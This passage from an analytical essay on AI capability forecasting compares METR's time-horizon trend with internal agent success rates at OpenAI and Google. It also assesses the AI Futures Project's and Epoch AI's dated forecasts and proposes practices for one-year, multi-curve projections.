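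Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared these data with METR's curve and concluded that the curve is badly misleading about present ability and future growth. At 80% reliability, the horizons that Naam infers from ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best model available on 1 September, the inferred horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's.

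OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If we treat two-to-four-hour tasks as 2.8 hours long and four-to-eight-hour tasks as 5.7 hours long, we can fit METR's formula to the two rates for each month.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
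| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the calculation extrapolates from two points to a horizon far below the shortest tasks it uses, and rounding in the published percentages alone could move the result to between 13 and 21 minutes. The Google figure comes from Naam's reading of the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October.

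One of the three objections Naam's essay addresses is that the ECI is the wrong starting point, and METR's measurements partly support it. METR's November update gives GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which would make Astra's about 7 to 10 hours. Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is about three to four times that. With that estimate, the benchmark horizon is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's internal one, so the factor of 133 looks much too large, but the factor of 33 still holds.

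The gap also depends on the reliability level. At 50% reliability, the task length is 40 hours on the benchmark and 2.2 hours inside OpenAI, a factor of about 18. The gap widens at higher reliability levels because agents inside OpenAI fail a fair number of short tasks, and their success rate falls less steeply with task length than it does on the benchmark.

The objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google can't explain a gap within OpenAI, which made GPT-6 Astra. Public tests don't show a 33-fold lead either. That would be five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace, but in October Epoch AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first on the ECI. Anthropic's unreleased models, or the way its staff use them, might still do better at real work. The redacted evidence in METR's assessment might settle this, and Naam reasonably criticises Anthropic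 for withholding it.

The objection about impossible tasks seems the strongest. Almost every benchmark task has a solution, but researchers at a company also ask for things that nobody could do, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist or making a bad idea work. If one in five of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same two success rates would imply horizons on the possible tasks of 4.1 hours at 50% reliability and 44 minutes at 80%. The gap to METR's figures would shrink to about tenfold at either level. If more than a fifth of the short tasks were impossible too, no system could reach 80% on them, so an 80% horizon would not exist however good the models became. Mistakes by the classifier that judges the outcomes would have a similar effect.

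The two horizons may also count human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project. Lewis mentions that METR's own engineers did tasks from maintaining METR's code about ten times faster than hired outsiders. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a 12-minute task there could take an outsider up to two hours. Combined with the correction for impossible tasks, this could close the gap entirely, but only if both corrections were near the top of their plausible ranges. OpenAI has described its estimates only in general terms, as the time a person would take. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. A real gap therefore seems likely, but it could be anywhere from a few times to about fifty times.

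Requiring success without help is also a strict standard. OpenAI's September post reported that people stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers evidently find such work useful, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some of them use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day.

A growing gap would matter more to a forecaster than a steady one. If internal work always lagged the benchmark by a factor of 18, every forecast date would be about 15 months later, but the slope would stay the same. Naam says the gap is widening, and the table supports this at 80% reliability, where the internal horizon hardly moved in seven months. At 50% reliability, the internal horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's chart. At those rates, the gap would roughly double every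 year.

However, the internal figures probably understate progress because the tasks change. OpenAI's September post describes researchers handing over longer and more complex work as agents improve, and if the tasks within each length band also get harder, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. Using a fixed task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared people randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 on the same problem, speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result, so it can't show whether the gain extends to work that needs judgement.

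## What the record implies for current forecasts

Forecasters who predict when AI will take over some kind of work usually extend a trend in some measurement, pick a threshold on it, and argue that a system past the threshold could do the work. If the threshold is n doublings away and each doubling takes d months, the predicted date is n × d months from now.

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, lays out these steps. It predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. The other estimates when RE-Bench will saturate, then adds the time needed to get from there to real programming work.

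Past forecasts have tested the trend step many times, mostly about a year ahead, and the usual error was around ten percentage points or one doubling of the time horizon. They have hardly tested the threshold step. If one forecaster thinks automating software engineering requires a one-month horizon and another thinks it requires a one-year horizon, their thresholds are 3.6 doublings apart. That is a difference of 13 months at the current pace, or 25 months at one doubling every seven months, and no past score shows which forecaster is right.

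Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that it is unclear what horizon an "automated coder" would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They define an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the part of uplift above 1 keeps doubling, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5. This ties the threshold more closely to real programming work, but uplift is much harder to measure than a test score.

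Where people could check a threshold, it was often too low. Systems solved the Winograd questions without convincing researchers that they had common sense, and in October 2026 the best models could not yet do Epoch AI's own work. Forecasts that infer use from ability have a mixed record. According to the blog Second Thoughts, uplift was only 17% of the predicted level when the AI Futures Project graded progress at 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027* (later about 75%). But AI companies' revenue, another measure of use, has since passed the scenario's figure.

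### The AI Futures Project's dates

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

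Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which relies on the curve of AECI scores, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up. That share of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which implies a 1.72-fold acceleration from AI, close to the 1.7-fold that Lifland and colleagues attribute to it. They then use several methods to reach a date.

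| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing gain in uplift from each extra point | July or December 2027 |
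| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Assumes that better software alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only simulated runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but they are far from independent, because most of them depend on about a year of data, much of it from one company. Many other forecasters revised their dates after the same METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several of these revisions, including those of Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Treating them as separate evidence for short timelines counts METR's estimate several times.

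That estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers it to 1.4, which would cut the acceleration due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.3. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

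Forecasts also depend on whether the recent gains reflect a single jump or a change in pace. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in pace, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. After a single jump, the ECI would keep gaining about 15 points a year. If the pace has changed, it would gain about 29. A year from now, the two forecasts would differ by almost a year of progress at the old rate.

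The February date needs particular caution. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their existing simulation in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Less than three months before doing this, even their most aggressive version had put the chance of that below 4%. The date therefore comes from the extreme runs of a model that had just failed a test. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later.

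In the typical run that survived the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But in METR's November update, public models were still weak at designing evaluations, which takes a good deal of research taste. Anthropic's internal models may do better, but METR's result is the most direct evidence available on the skill the forecast extrapolates.

Lifland and colleagues state most of the limitations themselves. They published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think it very unlikely that these undermine the main conclusions. They also say that staff may overstate their own uplift, and they call their analysis of why the model failed highly preliminary. However, most of their simpler methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, and including it would make the forecast dates earlier.

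The group's earlier revisions suggest that it has been adjusting too slowly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. In August he still gave a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. But Cotra's March forecast has so far been too high, which suggests that forecasters can also adjust too far. METR's estimate is a reason to expect earlier dates, but not as early as it would imply if it were exactly right.

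The forecast will also be hard to score because it isn't tied to a specific test, and its definition depends on what a company would prefer in a situation that may never come up. Its main assumption, that the speed-up in AECI scores will continue, is much easier to check. That assumption will have held if scores are still rising 1.9 times as fast in mid-2027 as they were before the speed-up.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

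Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extends trends in computing power and then test scores. Training compute has grown four to five times a year since 2010, and if that continues, the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as those of 2025. On existing trends, AI systems would solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026, RE-Bench in 2027 and FrontierMath as early as 2027.

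Each of these dates depends on what counts as solving the test. Faulty problems limit scores on SWE-bench Verified to about 84%, and Epoch AI has revised FrontierMath since the forecast.

For RE-Bench, the report assumed a maximum score of 1.5 and noted that the choice made little difference while scores were far below it. By the end of 2025 the record was 1.13, which is 75% of 1.5 but only 62% of the 1.82 maximum that Epoch AI later calculated. On the logit scale, the distance from the record to 90% of the maximum is more than 50% greater if the maximum is 1.82 rather than 1.5.

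Epoch AI limits its forecasts to tasks on which AI was already improving, and presents them as a minimum. The record supports that caution. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that arguably no benchmark thoroughly covered large open-ended software projects, such as building a new database. Five months later AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, though from unusually exact specifications.

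The report also cites growth in time horizons of 3.3 times a year. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, that rate gives about 11 hours for November 2026, but METR's figure for that month was about 40 hours. METR's change of tasks may explain some of the difference, but the gap is almost two doublings after only 15 months.

### How far the rates diverge

The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 and applies three doubling times that METR's data have supported at different points. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

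| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (pace reported in November 2026) | × 10 (400 hours) | × 100 (4,100 hours) | × 10,000 |
| 4.3 months (models since 2023, new tasks) | × 7 (280 hours) | × 48 (1,900 hours) | × 2,300 |
| 7 months (METR's headline rate in March 2025) | × 3.3 (130 hours) | × 11 (430 hours) | × 120 |
| Fastest compared with slowest | 3 times | 9 times | 90 times |

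After two years, the slowest rate gives a horizon of less than three months of work, and the fastest gives about two years of work. A forecast to 2030 based on one of these rates therefore depends mostly on which rate the forecaster chose.

Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that policymakers should watch the slope more than the latest point, because it matters little whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. That is right for forecasts of two years or more, but over one year the current level can matter more. If that level could be off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, its highest and lowest possible values are about 5 times apart, while the three growth rates give forecasts only 3 times apart after a year.

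### Whether the curve will bend

All three rates assume steady exponential growth. The main argument for an upward bend is that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and METR's study is the best evidence for it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's speed-up, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check the bottleneck finding because Anthropic redacted that analysis.

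A total's growth rate can also rise when none of its parts is speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share did. A frontier curve can steepen in a similar way when a fast-improving company starts setting the records, then settle at that company's own pace.

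The argument that the curves will bend downward is based on limits to money, chips and people. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that spending on computing power and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030, so progress will slow unless AI can sustain it by then. Figures in Epoch AI's report suggest a limit at about the same time. A leading training run used about 2.5% of all installed AI computing power. That total was growing 2.3-fold a year, while the computing power used in leading runs was growing four- to fivefold. If those rates continued for five years, one run would need between 40% and more than 100% of the world's AI chips.

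That limit comes too late to affect a forecast for 2027, but it makes any straight-line extrapolation into the 2030s less reliable. Growth could slow sooner, for example if companies have finished shifting computing power into reinforcement learning.

Scores from 2027 probably won't show whether doubling times are shrinking, constant or growing. For example, the next doubling could take 3.6 months, and each later one could take 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

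| Each doubling takes | One-month horizon reached in | One-year horizon reached in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 7.0 months | 16 months |
| The same time | 7.4 months | 20 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 7.8 months | 26 months |

In the top row, all the doublings together take only 36 months, so the horizon would pass any length by late 2029. Yet the three versions reach a one-month horizon within about three weeks of one another.

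Epoch AI had the same problem with real data. In April 2026 it fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a fixed date. It then tested each on later scores it had held back, over periods of up to 12 months. On most of its measures, several accelerating curves predicted about equally well, so it could not settle on a growth rate.

### What the disagreement is about

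*METR Time Horizons*, the post named for the tenfold yearly growth, argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI will saturate the benchmarks without matching people at most work, growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, or human-level AI will arrive in the late 2020s. Most current disagreement is about which of these to expect.

Extrapolating benchmark trends has a good record against sceptics. Forecasters who set aside the Cybench trend because the tasks looked hard were wrong, and so were those who thought language models would barely improve on MATH. Some forecasters who expected fast progress were also surprised in 2026, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. But extrapolation hasn't clearly beaten forecasters who looked at the curves and then used their judgement. The two did about equally well in the 2025 comparison.

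In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. The record of rising scores can't refute this view, because nearly all of those scores come from checkable tasks. Research taste is an open-ended skill, so the AI Futures Project's dates depend on the gap being narrower than Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think. A long series of results on tasks that people must judge would help settle the question, but such results go back only about a year.

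In a debate on 27 November 2026, the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. At the current pace, the time horizon would double about 45 times by then. Someone who accepts Erdil's median must expect growth to slow sharply, or believe that no finite horizon on such tests is enough for full automation. The accuracy of past one-year forecasts is little evidence for or against either view.

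### Practices the record supports

Forecasts should cover about a year and be updated often. Almost all the successful forecasts for language models and agents did this, and projections from the rates in the table already differ threefold after a year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who need a longer view treat forecasts as scenarios and agree in advance on what would make them reassess. One of their triggers is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself. With time horizons at about a working week in November 2026, that could happen within months.

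Forecasters should publish projections from several curve shapes and growth rates. METR's trend with a 196-day doubling time was too slow in both 2025 and 2026, and its trend with an 89-day doubling time was probably too fast in 2026, although both fit the past data. Readers would have learned more from the range between the two projections than from either one alone.

For any test with a maximum score, the forecast should state the assumed ceiling and the reason for it. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 84% would have removed nearly all of an eight-point error. Even on a scale without a maximum, the tasks can measure only up to a limit, as METR found with measurements above 16 hours.

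Every forecast should be compared with a baseline that assumes the latest score won't change, and the comparison should give that score's date, test version and rules. Otherwise, a forecaster can seem skilful by using an old record as the baseline. The *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench Verified beat the baseline under some limits on attempts per problem but not under others.

Benchmark scores and actual use need separate forecasts because they have moved at different speeds. METR's horizon might be 130 to 400 hours in November 2027, compared with 40 if it does not change. Agents used inside OpenAI had a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months. At that rate, it would reach about 12 hours a year later, or about 7 if it doubled every seven months. A company deciding how much work to hand over to agents should plan from the OpenAI estimates and check how often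 its own staff have to step in.
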